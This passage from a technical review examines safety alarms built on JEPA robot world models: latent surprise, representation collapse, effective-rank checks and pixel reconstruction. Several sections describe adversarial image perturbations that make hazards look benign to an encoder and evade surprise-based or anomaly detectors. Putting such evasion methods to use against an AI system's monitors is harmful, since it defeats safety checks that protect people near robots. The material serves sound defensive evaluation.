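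In one simulation, a car drove into a slippery zone that made it move 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The prediction error rose sharply as the car entered, and the filter steered it away from an obstacle. A filter based on the disagreement measure of Seo and colleagues did not react before the collision, because all its predictors made the same wrong forecast. The prediction error responded to the change in the car's motion, just as the alarm in the earlier example sounded only once the robot's wheels slipped on the oil.

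The method also worked on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the researchers fed the filters outdated camera images, the method rescued twice as many failing throws as the best competing filter. In a simulated task, its extra caution left more attempts unfinished. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) also reports that planning for worst-case disturbances in latent space made a simulated pouring task safer when the uncertainty came from incomplete observations.

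Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error will exceed the radius, provided that new runs resemble the calibration runs. The limit covers only errors in the latent, so it can hold even as the robot approaches a hazard that the latent does not contain. If someone put a block in front of the ball in the maze, the planner's latent would barely change. The prediction error and the radius would stay small, and the lowest V in the region would be nearly the same as for an empty corridor. The error could rise only when the ball hit the block and stopped, because the model had predicted that it would keep rolling.

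## How does representation collapse distort surprise, and do rank measures reveal it?

In the maze, the planner's latent lacked one fact, the position of the block, but it held enough to steer the ball. Training can also leave a latent with far less. Suppose a healthy latent has three numbers, which record a robot's position, its speed and the brightness of the floor. An unexpected film of oil changes only the brightness, by 0.5. An unexpected collision changes the position by 0.3 and the speed by 0.4. Each adds 0.25 to the squared error, unless the encoder has lost something:

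| Kind of loss | What the encoder does | Error from the oil | Error from the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Records all three quantities | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Complete collapse | Gives every frame the same latent | 0 | 0 |
| Dimensional collapse | Lets only the position vary | 0 | 0.09 |
| Selective omission | Records position, speed and a pattern on the wall | 0 | 0.25 |

After complete collapse, every event looks expected. Dimensional collapse weakens the surprise score for some events and removes it for any event that changes only the lost directions. Selective omission is the hardest to notice, because the score still works for events that don't depend on the omitted detail. This happened in Pendharkar's experiment, where the latents lost the bit that decided the reward but still used about 40 directions.

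### Training without a regularizer

Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, report what happens to LeWorldModel without SIGReg, the term that keeps its latents spread out. The squared error of forecasts five steps ahead fell more than ten-thousandfold, to about 0.000002. Planning with the same models got worse on all four tasks:

| Task | Success with SIGReg | Success without it |
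|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 92% | 2% |
| Walking between two rooms | 88% | 40% |
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 55.6% | 18% |
| Moving a cube | 74% | 48% |

Most of these figures come from a single set of 50 episodes, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain. But choosing the model with the lowest prediction error would have meant choosing the collapsed one every time.

### Rescaled latents

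Prediction error can also change because the latents change scale, even if they hold the same information. If the encoder and predictor both multiply their outputs by 0.1, every squared error becomes 100 times smaller. *Clin-JEPA* (2026), which presents a model of patients' health records, describes a training run in which the numbers in the latents became on average 16 times smaller than in a reference encoder, although the latents still used about as many directions. If they shrank evenly, squared errors would be 256 times smaller, and an alarm with the old threshold would probably never sound.

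Dividing the error by the variance of the latents removes the effect of uniform scaling but does not make scores from different models comparable. In *JEPA Policy*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained separate robot models for eight tasks and computed a normalized prediction error early in each of 5,200 episodes. Within every task, failed episodes tended to have higher errors than successful ones, with an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.75. When the researchers pooled the tasks, the AUROC was 0.501, no better than guessing, because the typical error differed from task to task.

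Scaling can also differ between directions. Let Σ be the covariance of the physical state in the training data and A a linear encoder. Kang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models*, point out that if the latents have variance 1 in every direction, as SIGReg requires, then AΣAᵀ = I, and the squared latent distance for a physical difference Δx is

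‖AΔx‖² = Δxᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δx

Each physical difference therefore counts in inverse proportion to how much that quantity varied in training. If a robot's position had a standard deviation of 1 m and its tilt one of 0.01 radians, a position error of 0.05 m adds 0.0025 to the score, while a tilt error of 0.05 radians adds 25. This may help an alarm detect tilting, but it gives little weight to errors in quantities that normally vary a lot, such as the distance to the nearest person. Kang and colleagues prove that a planner using distances weighted this way can keep choosing the wrong action even as prediction error approaches zero and the latents stay fully spread out.

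Adding the same constant to every latent doesn't change the squared distance between forecast and observation, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. But it can ruin a score based on cosine similarity, which compares directions measured from zero. In *NeurDuo-EEG* (2026), a model of brain recordings produced latents for different recordings that had a cosine similarity of 1.0000. Subtracting the component that all the latents shared reduced the similarity to 0.013, which showed that a large constant had been hiding the differences between recordings.

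### Effective rank

Effective rank estimates how many directions the latents use. Engineers collect latents for many frames, find the directions along which they vary, and compute each direction's share p of the total. The effective rank is

exp( − Σ p ln p )

When four directions each hold a 0.25 share of the variation, the effective rank is 4. With shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it is about 1.18, because almost all the variation lies along one direction. Multiplying all latents by the same number leaves the shares unchanged, so effective rank cannot detect uniform shrinkage like that in *Clin-JEPA*.

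Some researchers compute the shares from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along each direction. Others use the singular values of the table of latents, which are proportional to the square roots of those variances if the average latent is zero. Taking square roots makes low-variance directions count for more. If the shares of variance are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the effective rank is 1.18 from eigenvalues and 2.23 from singular values. Ranks from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

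In 2007, Olivier Roy and Martin Vetterli proposed effective rank, which is computed from singular values. In 2022, Quentin Garrido and colleagues turned it into RankMe, a way to choose among trained encoders without labelled data. RankMe relies on the observation that encoders with a higher effective rank tended to do better on later tasks.

A high rank can also come from noise, which LiDAR, proposed in 2023 by Vimal Thilak and colleagues, is designed to discount. It makes several altered copies of each image, compares how much latents vary between images with how much they vary between copies of the same image, and computes an effective rank from the eigenvalues of that ratio. Suppose latents vary along two directions, with a total variance of 1.01 in each. In the first, differences between images account for 1 and differences between copies for 0.01. In the second, the figures are reversed.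 Ordinary effective rank is 2, while LiDAR gives about 1.00. But LiDAR's result depends on the alterations used. If they include lighting changes that look like oil, LiDAR treats a direction that records oil as noise.

### How training prevents collapse

Many JEPAs use a second copy of the encoder to produce the targets. This copy's weights slowly follow those of the main encoder, for example by closing a thousandth of the gap at each step, and gradient descent does not adjust them. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, lists I-JEPA and V-JEPA among the models that use such moving-average targets. It also notes that a frozen target network provably prevents collapse, at least for linear encoders. However, according to *What masking geometry works best for EEG foundation models?* (2026), Mo and Tong showed in 2024 that I-JEPA's moving average alone does not reliably prevent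 complete collapse, and they added terms like those of VICReg.

VICReg and SIGReg directly counter dimensional collapse by penalizing latents that vary along too few directions, but they do not specify which features provide the variation.

A second training task can also keep latents varied. The models of Xu and colleagues learn to predict an expert's actions together with the future latent, without a moving average or a regularizer. Removing the action task in one run lowered the effective rank, computed after subtracting the average latent, from 181 to 24 out of a possible 384. Adding SIGReg to the complete method lowered success on all five tasks tested, and on one of them to zero in all three runs. Xu and colleagues suspect that SIGReg constrained the latents too much, but they tried only one weight for it.

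### Collapse early in training

A model can also collapse for a while and then recover. *Understanding Early Collapse in Predictive World-Model Pretraining* describes a phase of thousands of steps in which prediction loss falls rapidly while the latents remain useless for other tasks. The paper attributes this to a moving-average target that stays too close to the encoder, which makes prediction trivial. That can't be the only cause, because Xu and colleagues saw a similar phase without a moving average. In four runs, prediction loss fell by 97.7 percent in the first 1,000 steps, and by then 32 directions held at least 95 percent of the variance. The latents later partly spread out again.

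De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, analyse when latents escape from collapse. They study a linear JEPA whose latents are all close to zero. Along each direction, the prediction target pushes the latent to grow with strength γ, and the predictor's own output pushes it to shrink with strength σ. With μ = γ/σ and β as the speed of the moving average, the growth rate r solves

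r² + (β + σ) r + βσ (1 − μ) = 0

The direction grows exactly when μ is greater than 1, because the equation then has a positive solution. For σ = 1 and μ = 2, the growth rate is 0.41 when β = 1 and 0.08 when β = 0.1, so a slower moving average delays the escape but does not prevent it. The number of directions with μ above 1 also limits how many the latents can use when they leave the collapsed state. De Melo Costa and colleagues, who compute effective rank from singular values, confirmed the predicted boundary in more than 800 configurations of a JEPA for tabular data. The theory describes only the start of training, so it does not show which features a model has kept by the end.

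Because representations can collapse early in training, a falling prediction error is weak evidence that an alarm based on it is improving. If engineers keep training a robot's world model after deployment, they need to set a new alarm threshold and recheck the latents for each version, even if normal scores have improved.

### A completely collapsed encoder with a high rank

LeWorldModel has a small network, called a projector, between the encoder's raw output and the latent that SIGReg and the predictor use. The projector includes batch normalization, which subtracts the average over a batch of frames. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SADL*, show that this creates a blind spot. If P is the projector, h the raw output for a frame and c any constant vector added to the output for every frame, then

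P(h + c) = P(h)

Therefore, no loss computed after the projector can reduce c. In an untrained LeWorldModel, such a constant makes up nearly all of the raw output, and differences between frames account for only 0.01 percent of the output's energy, or squared size.

Sun and colleagues propose an additional loss term, SADL, that acts on the raw output when that output varies too little for the latent to satisfy the regularizer. They trained LeWorldModel on four tasks at once, with ten runs per setting, and computed effective rank from the covariance of the raw outputs. The table shows results after one pass through the training data.

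| Training | Planning success | Energy that differs between frames | Effective rank | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 0.01% | 33.2 | 0.078 |
| No regularizer | 24.1% | Below 0.0001% | 69.4 | 6.377 |
| SIGReg | 31.9% | 3.3% | 14.5 | 0.995 |
| SIGReg and SADL | 65.0% | 98.6% | 52.7 | 0.017 |

The models without a regularizer collapsed completely, yet had the highest effective rank. Sun and colleagues explain that the covariance was so close to zero that only numerical noise remained, spread over many directions. Singular values computed without subtracting the average would have given a rank of about 1, because identical latents all point the same way. Engineers should therefore check how much the latents vary before computing a rank.

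Prediction loss rose in these collapsed models, whereas Min and colleagues saw it fall almost to zero. Batch normalization may explain the rise, because it divides by the variation within a batch, which can magnify noise when that variation is tiny. *What masking geometry works best for EEG foundation models?* also treats a prediction loss above 10,000 as a sign that training has collapsed. An alarm built on a collapsed encoder could stay silent or sound constantly, without giving any information about the scene.

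By the end of training, five of the ten SIGReg runs had collapsed, meaning that less than 5 percent of the energy differed between frames. With a slower software routine for the same attention calculation, none of ten runs collapsed, but all were still degraded. In one comparison, the first measurable difference between the two routines was about 0.000000015. With SADL, all ten runs stayed healthy. SADL also raised success with eight different regularizers, from 24–48 percent to 63–75 percent.

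### A rare feature hardly changes the rank

Effective rank gives little weight to rare features. Suppose latents vary along 100 directions with variance 1 each. Oil appears in one frame in a thousand and moves the latent by 1 along a direction of its own. The variance along that direction is about 0.001, which raises the effective rank from 100 to 100.008. If the encoder later loses the oil, the effective rank drops by 0.008. Effective rank is more sensitive when computed from singular values instead of variances, but it still drops by only 0.14.

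Effective rank falls only slightly even when the lost feature has a strong signal. If the oil moves the latent by 10, an unexpected oil film adds 100 to the squared error, which could easily trigger an alarm. Losing that feature lowers the effective rank by 0.33, or by 0.68 when computed from singular values. Engineers estimate rank from a sample, and a random sample of 1,000 frames has a 37 percent chance of containing no oil. If the encoder represents a harmless detail in place of the oil, the rank may not drop at all.

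### A Graph-JEPA that passed both checks

Researchers often combine effective rank with a linear probe. *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing* (Rabby and Auer, 2026) describes a model that passed both checks but was still useless for its purpose. Rabby and Auer divided 57,903 scientific articles into parts such as claims, methods and results, and trained a JEPA to predict the latent of a hidden part from the other parts of the same article. A probe identified an article's field from the latents with 87.1 percent accuracy, compared with under 5 percent for always guessing the most common field. The effective rank, for which they cite Roy and Vetterli's definition based on singular values, was between 18 and 47 out of 128.

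They then tested whether the predicted latent could pick out the right article from the whole collection. A perfect ranking recovers about 14.4 bits of information, and a random one recovers none. The model recovered 0.00 bits. Averaging the text features of the visible parts, with no training, recovered 14.28 bits, and a keyword search recovered 14.34, so the information was available in the input but the trained model did not use it.

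After training, the latents encoded the type of the hidden part instead of the article it came from. Differences between articles accounted for 86 percent of the variance in the input features but 0.39 percent in the latents, while the share from differences between types rose from 0.4 to 99.61 percent. Rabby and Auer prove that this solves the training task perfectly, since the predictor receives the type as an input and can reach zero loss if the target depends only on the type. In a related experiment, one model reached a loss of about 10⁻²⁵ while recovering only 2 percent of the available information.

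A robot's encoder could fail in the same way. Suppose its latent encodes only which of 50 aisles the robot is in, and the predictor uses the robot's actions to predict the next aisle exactly. The surprise score is then zero no matter what is on the floor. The effective rank is still 49 if the robot visits all aisles equally often and their latents are equally far apart, because 50 such points spread out evenly in 49 directions around their average.

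The Graph-JEPA's failure was visible in its predictions, which had an effective rank of only 1.9 across 4,000 different queries. Comparing the rank of predictions with that of observed latents takes very little compute, and a large gap is a warning sign. In the aisle example, however, the two ranks would match because the predictions would be perfect.

Rank and probe accuracy moved in opposite directions when Rabby and Auer varied the model. Summing the nodes of each part lowered the effective rank to 1.25 and raised the probe's accuracy to 96.3 percent. Rescaling the input features to vary equally in all directions raised the rank of the inputs to 311 out of 384 and lowered the probe's accuracy to 75.5 percent. Neither change recovered any information about which article was hidden.

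### What to measure beside rank

The training loss is a poor substitute for these checks. Radha and Goktas (2026) argue in *UWM-JEPA* that regularizers such as VICReg keep the total loss near a fixed value above zero, so the curves of healthy and collapsed models can look almost the same. For example, a healthy model might have a prediction loss of 0.5 and a penalty of 0, while a collapsed model has a prediction loss of 0 and a penalty of 0.5. Plotting the two terms separately would expose this case, but it would not reveal that an encoder had discarded a single feature.

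Radha and Goktas instead used both the effective rank of the covariance and a linear probe for a hidden velocity, and counted a model as collapsed if it failed either check. One baseline failed mainly because of its low rank. Another had a reasonable rank, but the probe explained only about 2 percent of the variation in velocity. Either check alone could have missed one of these failures. The probe worked because the researchers knew in advance that velocity mattered. A probe for an article's field could not show that the Graph-JEPA had lost the article itself.

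Tests of whether a forecast matches the right future can also miss lost detail. When Xu and colleagues removed the action task, the effective rank fell to 24, but the model's accuracy at picking the true future latent out of 256 candidates rose from 52.5 to 97.6 percent. The few remaining directions were easy to predict. The candidates also came from different moments, so a model could tell them apart without recording any particular hazard. A stricter test would include pairs of candidates that differ only in the hazard, like the paired scenes in the maze test.

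A rank measure is therefore useful mainly as a warning when rank drops. If the effective rank of a working model suddenly falls, its latents have probably lost whole directions, and engineers should stop relying on its surprise score until they know why. A rank that has always been low is harder to interpret, because the scene may simply have little to record. The cactus game, for example, has only eight quantities. A high rank shows that the latents in the sample vary in many directions, provided that their total variance is well above numerical noise, but it doesn't show that any of those directions responds to oil. To test that, engineers still have to stage the hazard and measure how much it changes the surprise score.

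## Can a dangerous input be made to look benign to the encoder?

An encoder can pass a staged test for a hazard and still fail when someone deliberately alters the image. In the familiar adversarial example, a change too small for a person to notice moves the latent a long way. This might stop a robot on a dry floor by moving the latent far from the forecast. In a collision, two images with different content have the same or nearly the same latent. If an oily floor has the latent of a dry one, the robot keeps driving.

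One altered image can show that an encoder is both too sensitive to small pixel changes and too insensitive to content. Suppose an attacker slightly alters a picture of an oily floor until its latent matches that of a dry floor. The tiny change in pixels has moved the latent a long way from that of the original picture. The altered picture also now has the same latent as a picture of the dry floor, despite showing different content. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, point out that these two descriptions differ only in which image is used as the reference.

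If the two latents are identical, every score computed from them is identical too, as for any two states on one fiber. If they are merely close, the triangle inequality limits how much the scores can differ. Let z be the latent of the dry floor, z′ that of the altered picture and ẑ the forecast. Then

‖z′ − ẑ‖ ≤ ‖z − ẑ‖ + ‖z′ − z‖

Suppose the dry floor's latent would be 1.0 from the forecast, and the altered picture's latent is within 0.1 of the dry floor's. The altered picture's latent is then at most 1.1 from the forecast, so the picture will probably pass a threshold that tolerates normal variation.

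### Altering one image to match another

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) showed in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* that it is easy to make an image classifier represent two unrelated photographs similarly. They altered the first photograph in each pair until its representation in a late layer resembled that of the second. No pixel changed by more than 10 levels out of 255, so the altered photograph looked almost the same as before. In a test with 100 random pairs, the network never gave the altered photograph its original class, and in 95 percent of cases it gave the class of the second photograph.

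The altered photographs' representations were not unusual either. In 71 percent of pairs, the altered photograph and the second photograph had the same three nearest neighbours among the representations of training images. The altered photographs were also typical under a probability model fitted to the surrounding natural images. A detector that looks for latents far from the training data would therefore be unlikely to flag them.

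*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* confirmed in 2019 that ordinary networks have this weakness. It reports that pairs of images with very different content but nearly identical representations are easy to construct.

### Changing the content while the output stays fixed

In 2018, Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that loses no information and can run backwards. Its last layer holds as many numbers as the image, but only the first 1,000 determine the class. They combined the first 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the rest from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the classifier's output was exactly the same as for the first.

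The reversible network had an error rate of 29.5 percent on ImageNet, close to the 30.4 percent of a standard network, ResNet-18, so the result can't be attributed to a weak network. The researchers also produced approximate collisions in a larger standard network that is not reversible. In the reversible network, the change still showed up in the numbers that the classifier ignored, so an alarm that read all of them could have detected it. An encoder that reduces a frame to 192 numbers keeps no such extra numbers for an alarm to read.

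Jacobsen and colleagues traced the problem to cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. It rewards correct labels, so a network that can identify the class from a few features gains little from using the others. To test this, they added a single pixel to each picture of a handwritten digit, in a position that indicated which digit it was. A standard network made no errors in training. When the researchers removed the pixel, it misclassified 73.8 percent of the digits, although their shapes had not changed.

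They then added a second classifier that tried to read the digit from the numbers the first one ignored, and trained the network to prevent this. This lowered the reversible network's error when the pixel was removed from 57.1 to 34.7 percent. The method needs labels, and it protects only the information the labels describe. JEPAs do not train with cross-entropy, but fixed backgrounds caused a similar problem for them. The JEPAs could satisfy the loss by encoding the background, so their latents left out the moving dot.

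### Images that only the network recognizes

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for other inputs that a network treats as equivalent to a given natural image. They adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activity in a chosen layer as the image did. They call the result a model metamer, after the term for physically different colours that look the same to people.

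People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They recognized most of those made from early layers but did little better than guessing on those made from the last layers. Many of these last-layer images looked like noise, but the network classified them the same way as the originals. The results were similar for four self-supervised networks, so training without labels does not prevent such collisions.

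A metamer of an empty aisle could look like television static to a person and still have the same latent as the aisle. The experiment shows how much images with the same latent can differ, but because each metamer came from a deliberate search, it does not show how often a camera would record such an image.

### Robustness to small changes can hide a hazard

The usual defense against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which engineers search for small pixel changes that alter the network's answer and teach it to give the original answer anyway. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues argue in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that this can make collisions worse. In their extreme case, which resembles complete collapse, a network gives every image the same answer. It resists every small change, but every dangerous image collides with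 every safe one.

A milder version of the problem arises because the number of altered pixels, or the size of their change, is a poor measure of how much an image's meaning has changed. Suppose a film of oil changes no pixel by more than 3 levels. An encoder that has learned to keep its latent constant under any change of up to 4 levels per pixel will ignore the oil.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, demonstrated this on handwritten digits. They used a network that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its original, correct label for 87 percent of test images, as long as no pixel changed by more than 40 percent of the range from black to white. They then altered digits within that limit so that people would read them differently, for example by turning a 3 into a 5. The guarantee still held,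 but the labels it preserved were often no longer correct. The network agreed with people on 63 percent of 100 automatically altered images and on only 12 percent of 50 altered by hand.

A limit of 40 percent allows far larger changes than most attacks on photographs use. However, Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained against changes below 10 percent were more vulnerable to such collisions than an undefended network. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced this vulnerability but did not eliminate it.

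The evidence for adversarial training is more favourable at internal layers, which matter more for latent surprise than the final label does. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work found the opposite effect in these layers, where images with different content but similar representations are hard to find in adversarially trained networks. Feather and colleagues found that people recognized more metamers from such networks, though not all. Adversarial training may therefore remove some collisions from an encoder's latents, but it cannot preserve a hazard whose entire effect on the image is within the range of changes the encoder has learned to ignore.

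### An attack on LeWorldModel

In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested collisions on LeWorldModel, a JEPA world model. In its block-pushing task, the planner receives camera frames and a picture of the goal, then searches for actions that bring the predicted latent close to the goal's latent. The researchers altered images so that each image's latent matched that of a scene with the block in a different place.

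A separate probe placed the block closer to the false position than to the true one in 73 percent of scenes when each pixel was changed by at most 4 levels and the two positions were about 17 pixels apart. Raising the limit to 8 levels increased this to 98 percent. Changing only the goal picture by 4 levels cut planning success from 87 to 32 percent. Random noise of up to 8 levels had no effect.

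SIGReg gave no protection because it controls how latents are distributed across many images, not how far one latent moves when its image changes. In the encoder for the robot-arm task, shifting the checkered pattern on the floor while the arm stayed in the same position moved the latent by a squared distance of 223, more than the 193 from moving the arm by 23 degrees.

### When the false image must also fit the forecast

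To avoid an alarm in a world model, an input's latent must be close to the one the predictor expects at that moment, not just to the latent of some harmless scene. Bhosikar and colleagues measured how often latent surprise detected their attack, with the threshold set for 5 percent false alarms. They tested changes of 2, 4 and 8 levels.

| Altered images | Surprise, compared with normal | Clips flagged |
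|---|---|---|
| One camera frame | 23 to 116 times | 100% |
| Every camera frame | 3.4 to 5.6 times | 44 to 59% |
| Goal picture | Not computed | None |

Altering one frame makes the block appear to jump, much like the teleported objects in the original tests of LeWorldModel. If every frame shows the same displacement, the predictor also starts from false latents, so its error on the next false latent is smaller. The error may still rise above normal because the displaced block seems to move without the agent touching it. The error is never computed on the goal image, because the predictor does not forecast it.

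A determined attacker might be detected less often than these rates suggest. The researchers matched each frame to a false scene without using the predictor, so they did not test an attack aimed at the forecast. They also moved objects but did not make any disappear. It is therefore still untested whether an attacker could hide an obstacle from latent surprise throughout a robot's approach.

Work on reinforcement learning agents suggests that perfect concealment is possible in principle. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) studies false observations that have the same statistics as normal ones. In a warehouse version of its simplest example, the floor is oily on a third of days and dry on the rest. An attacker who always shows the opposite deceives the robot every day, but the robot sees oil on two thirds of days, so the attack can be detected. If the attacker instead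 shows a dry floor on every oily day and an oily floor on half of the dry days, the robot still sees oil on a third of days. It is wrong on two thirds of days, and no test of its observations can reveal the attack.

The same holds for longer sequences if the false observations follow the environment's normal dynamics, including its response to the agent's actions. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained approximate attacks of this kind on several simulated control tasks. These attacks were much harder than earlier ones for both automated detectors and human participants to detect. The attacked agents were not JEPAs, but a surprise score can do no better than the ideal test in their proof, because it uses the same observations.

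### Attacks on anomaly detectors

Detectors for factory defects are also vulnerable. Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, attacked a detector that compares DINOv2 latents of image patches with those from four normal images. Changes of at most 8 levels per pixel reduced its image-level AUROC on MVTec AD from 97.5 to 25.8 percent.

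A result below 50 percent means the detector usually ranked normal images as more anomalous than defective ones. The researchers had altered both kinds of image, moving defective patches towards the normal latents and normal patches away from them. The result therefore combines collisions with ordinary adversarial examples and overstates what an attacker could achieve by hiding defects alone.

### How much access the attacks need

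Khan and Krawczyk assumed that the attacker had the encoder's weights, extra normal images and a map of each defect. Bhosikar and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the weights and pictures of the false scene. Both worked on digital images, so an attacker would need to control the camera feed or, for the goal picture, edit it once beforehand. Neither study tested objects placed in front of a real camera.

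Bhosikar and colleagues repeated their attack on four tasks, each time with access to that task's encoder. They leave open whether an image made for one encoder would work against another. Older results suggest that it often would not. Sabour and colleagues found that other networks misclassified 54 percent of their altered photographs, but usually not as the class of the photograph each was altered to match. Feather and colleagues found that other networks generally failed to recognize metamers from the last layers of a standard network. A failed match could even help an alarm, because an unexpected latent may raise the score.

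This is some reason to keep an encoder's weights private. Privacy is little help for robots that use DINOv2 or another public encoder, and an attacker could still find collisions in a private encoder by trial and error.

### What the defenses cost

Khan and Krawczyk tested randomization as a defense. Their detector examines eight slightly shifted copies of each image, so that an attack no longer lines up with the grid of patches, and takes the median score at each position. A small additional network, trained on the four normal images, moves altered latents back towards normal ones. Together these raised the AUROC under attack from 25.8 to 76.2 percent. The AUROC was 67.1 percent against an attacker who took the defense into account.

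The defended detector's AUROC of 67.1 percent under attack is still far below the 97.7 percent it reached without one. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the detector catches about 15 percent of defects under attack at a 5 percent false alarm rate, compared with 88 percent without an attack. Random shifts alone did little, with an AUROC of 53.7 percent. The method also runs the encoder eight times per image, which a robot with a small onboard computer may not be able to do for every frame.

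Training the encoder against attacks avoids the repeated passes but can lose the benefits of a large pretrained encoder. In the same comparison, PatchGuard, a detector trained this way on the full set of normal images, had an AUROC of 92.7 percent without an attack and 68.3 percent with one. On VisA, however, its AUROC under attack was higher than the randomized detector's, at 75.8 percent compared with 61.8 percent.

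A certified bound limits how far a small change to the image can move the latent. Suppose the latent can move by at most a tenth of the change in the image, and an attacker can change the image by 2 units. If a blocked aisle and a clear one have latents 5 apart, the attacker can shrink that gap by at most 0.2. But a sheen of oil that changes the image by 2 units also moves the latent by at most 0.2. Certification can therefore stop an attacker from hiding a large, conspicuous hazard while making a faint one harder to detect.

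Using several different encoders could make an attack harder, because networks tend to have different metamers and the attacker would have to match all the latents at once. Each added encoder requires more computation, and its alarm adds false alarms. None of these studies measured how much harder a combined attack on several world-model encoders would be.

Another option is to check the raw input. Smoothing an image or rounding its pixel values may remove an attack of 4 levels, but it may also remove a sheen of 3 levels. Comparing pixels with an expected image has an advantage because an attacker who barely alters the picture leaves the hazard visible. Bhosikar and colleagues suggest comparing the goal picture's latent with the first camera frame's. They tested none of their proposed defenses, and they warn that attackers who know about a detector often defeat it. Franzmeyer and colleagues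 conclude that software may not be enough and recommend also protecting the hardware and the wider system, which could include the link between the camera and the computer.

### Collisions without an attacker

Ordinary damage to an image rarely imitates a deliberate attack. In LeWorldModel, random noise moved the latent by at most 0.42, while making it encode a false position for the block required a movement of 7 to 18 in a particular direction. Resistance to ordinary damage is also no evidence of resistance to attack. Alrasheed and colleagues found that a planner using V-JEPA 2.1 completed 83 of 180 simulated episodes with corrupted or partly hidden images, compared with 1 for VideoMAEv2, but nobody in that test searched for a harmful change. *Flow-JEPA* (2026) reports that even changes in the appearance of irrelevant parts of the scene made one world model plan worse.

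Accidental collisions usually arise because training has removed the hazard from the latent. The block in the maze, for example, would stay hidden in every frame. But in LeWorldModel, a probe could read the block's position from the latent of an unaltered image to within about 1.2 pixels, and only the altered images concealed it.

The two problems therefore need different remedies. If an encoder discards information about oil, encoding eight shifted copies of the frame won't recover it, and neither will keeping the weights secret. Retraining the encoder to record oil can fix this, but an attacker may still find an image of an oily floor that the new encoder maps close to images of dry floors.

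## Does comparing predictions with raw pixels recover what latent surprise misses?

When an encoder ignores a film of oil that the camera recorded, the oil is still visible in the pixels. A world model can use those pixels if it has a reconstruction head, or decoder, which is a network D that turns a latent back into an image. The reconstruction error compares this image with the real frame o:

R(o) = average over all pixels of ( o − D(f(o)) )²

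Suppose a dry floor and an oily one have the same latent. The decoder then produces the same image for both. If it was trained on dry floors, that image shows a dry floor, which matches the dry frame but not the oily one. The impossibility result in *Latent Safety Filters* covers only calculations on latents and actions, so it doesn't apply to R, which also depends on the frame.

One picture cannot match two different frames, so by the triangle inequality, at least one of the two reconstruction errors must be a quarter or more of the mean squared difference between the frames. The inequality does not determine which error is that large. If half of the training frames had shown oil, the decoder would draw a half-strength film of oil on every floor, and both frames would have the same error.

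Reconstruction error and latent surprise respond to different events. If a robot drops a part and the encoder records where it landed, latent surprise rises because the forecast was wrong. Reconstruction error stays low because the decoder reproduces the part on the floor. When the encoder ignores the oil, reconstruction error rises and latent surprise stays low. Engineers can also decode the forecast and compare it with the next frame. This pixel prediction error can rise in both cases, but it also rises with anything else the predictor could not forecast.

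### Three places for a decoder

In models such as Dreamer, the decoder trains with the encoder and pushes it to keep visible detail, as reconstruction did in Pendharkar's study. But once the encoder keeps a hazard, the decoder can reproduce it and R falls, so the warning has to come from the latents. Ward and colleagues found such a signal in a simulated block-pushing task, using an encoder pretrained to reconstruct images. Their world model's uncertainty was generally higher after they recoloured the block or reduced its friction.

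Engineers can instead add a decoder to a frozen encoder. The decoder cannot restore lost detail to the latent, but comparing its output with the real frame can expose the mismatch. If the decoder is trained to minimize squared error, it learns to output the average of the training frames that share a latent. Everything the encoder dropped then shows up as error, including irrelevant detail such as leaves and flicker.

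The third design leaves the world model unchanged and runs a separate detector on the camera images. The detector may keep details that the world model's encoder discards, but it can't recover anything the camera missed. A common choice is an autoencoder, which is an encoder and decoder trained together to reproduce normal images.

Ward and colleagues tested an autoencoder on their cable-plugging robot. It caught 45.8 percent of failed runs, compared with 87.5 percent for latent prediction error, and raised more false alarms. The autoencoder scored each moment separately, while the world model used for latent prediction error had a history of images and movements. An empty gripper is normal before the robot picks up a cable, so a single image may not show that it has dropped one. Reconstruction error also did worse on the gauge-reading robot of Ho and colleagues. But both robots' encoders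 had learned to reconstruct images, so neither study tested an encoder known to have discarded information about the hazard, which is where pixel error could help most.

### What different latents let a decoder draw

*Reconstruction or Semantics?* (Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues, 2026) compared six frozen encoders by training the same kind of predictor on each, using about 60,000 robot-arm demonstrations. Three encoders had learned to reconstruct images. The other three, including V-JEPA 2.1, had learned more abstract features. Separately trained decoders turned the latents of these three into pictures.

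The abstract latents held more information about what the robot was doing. Estimates of its actions from V-JEPA 2.1's latents correlated at 0.83 with the true actions, compared with 0.51 to 0.63 for the reconstruction encoders. A classifier also identified whether a task had succeeded with about 90 percent accuracy from the abstract latents, compared with 84 to 87 percent from the reconstruction encoders. Replacing a JEPA encoder with one trained for reconstruction may therefore capture faint details better but make it harder to follow the course of the task.

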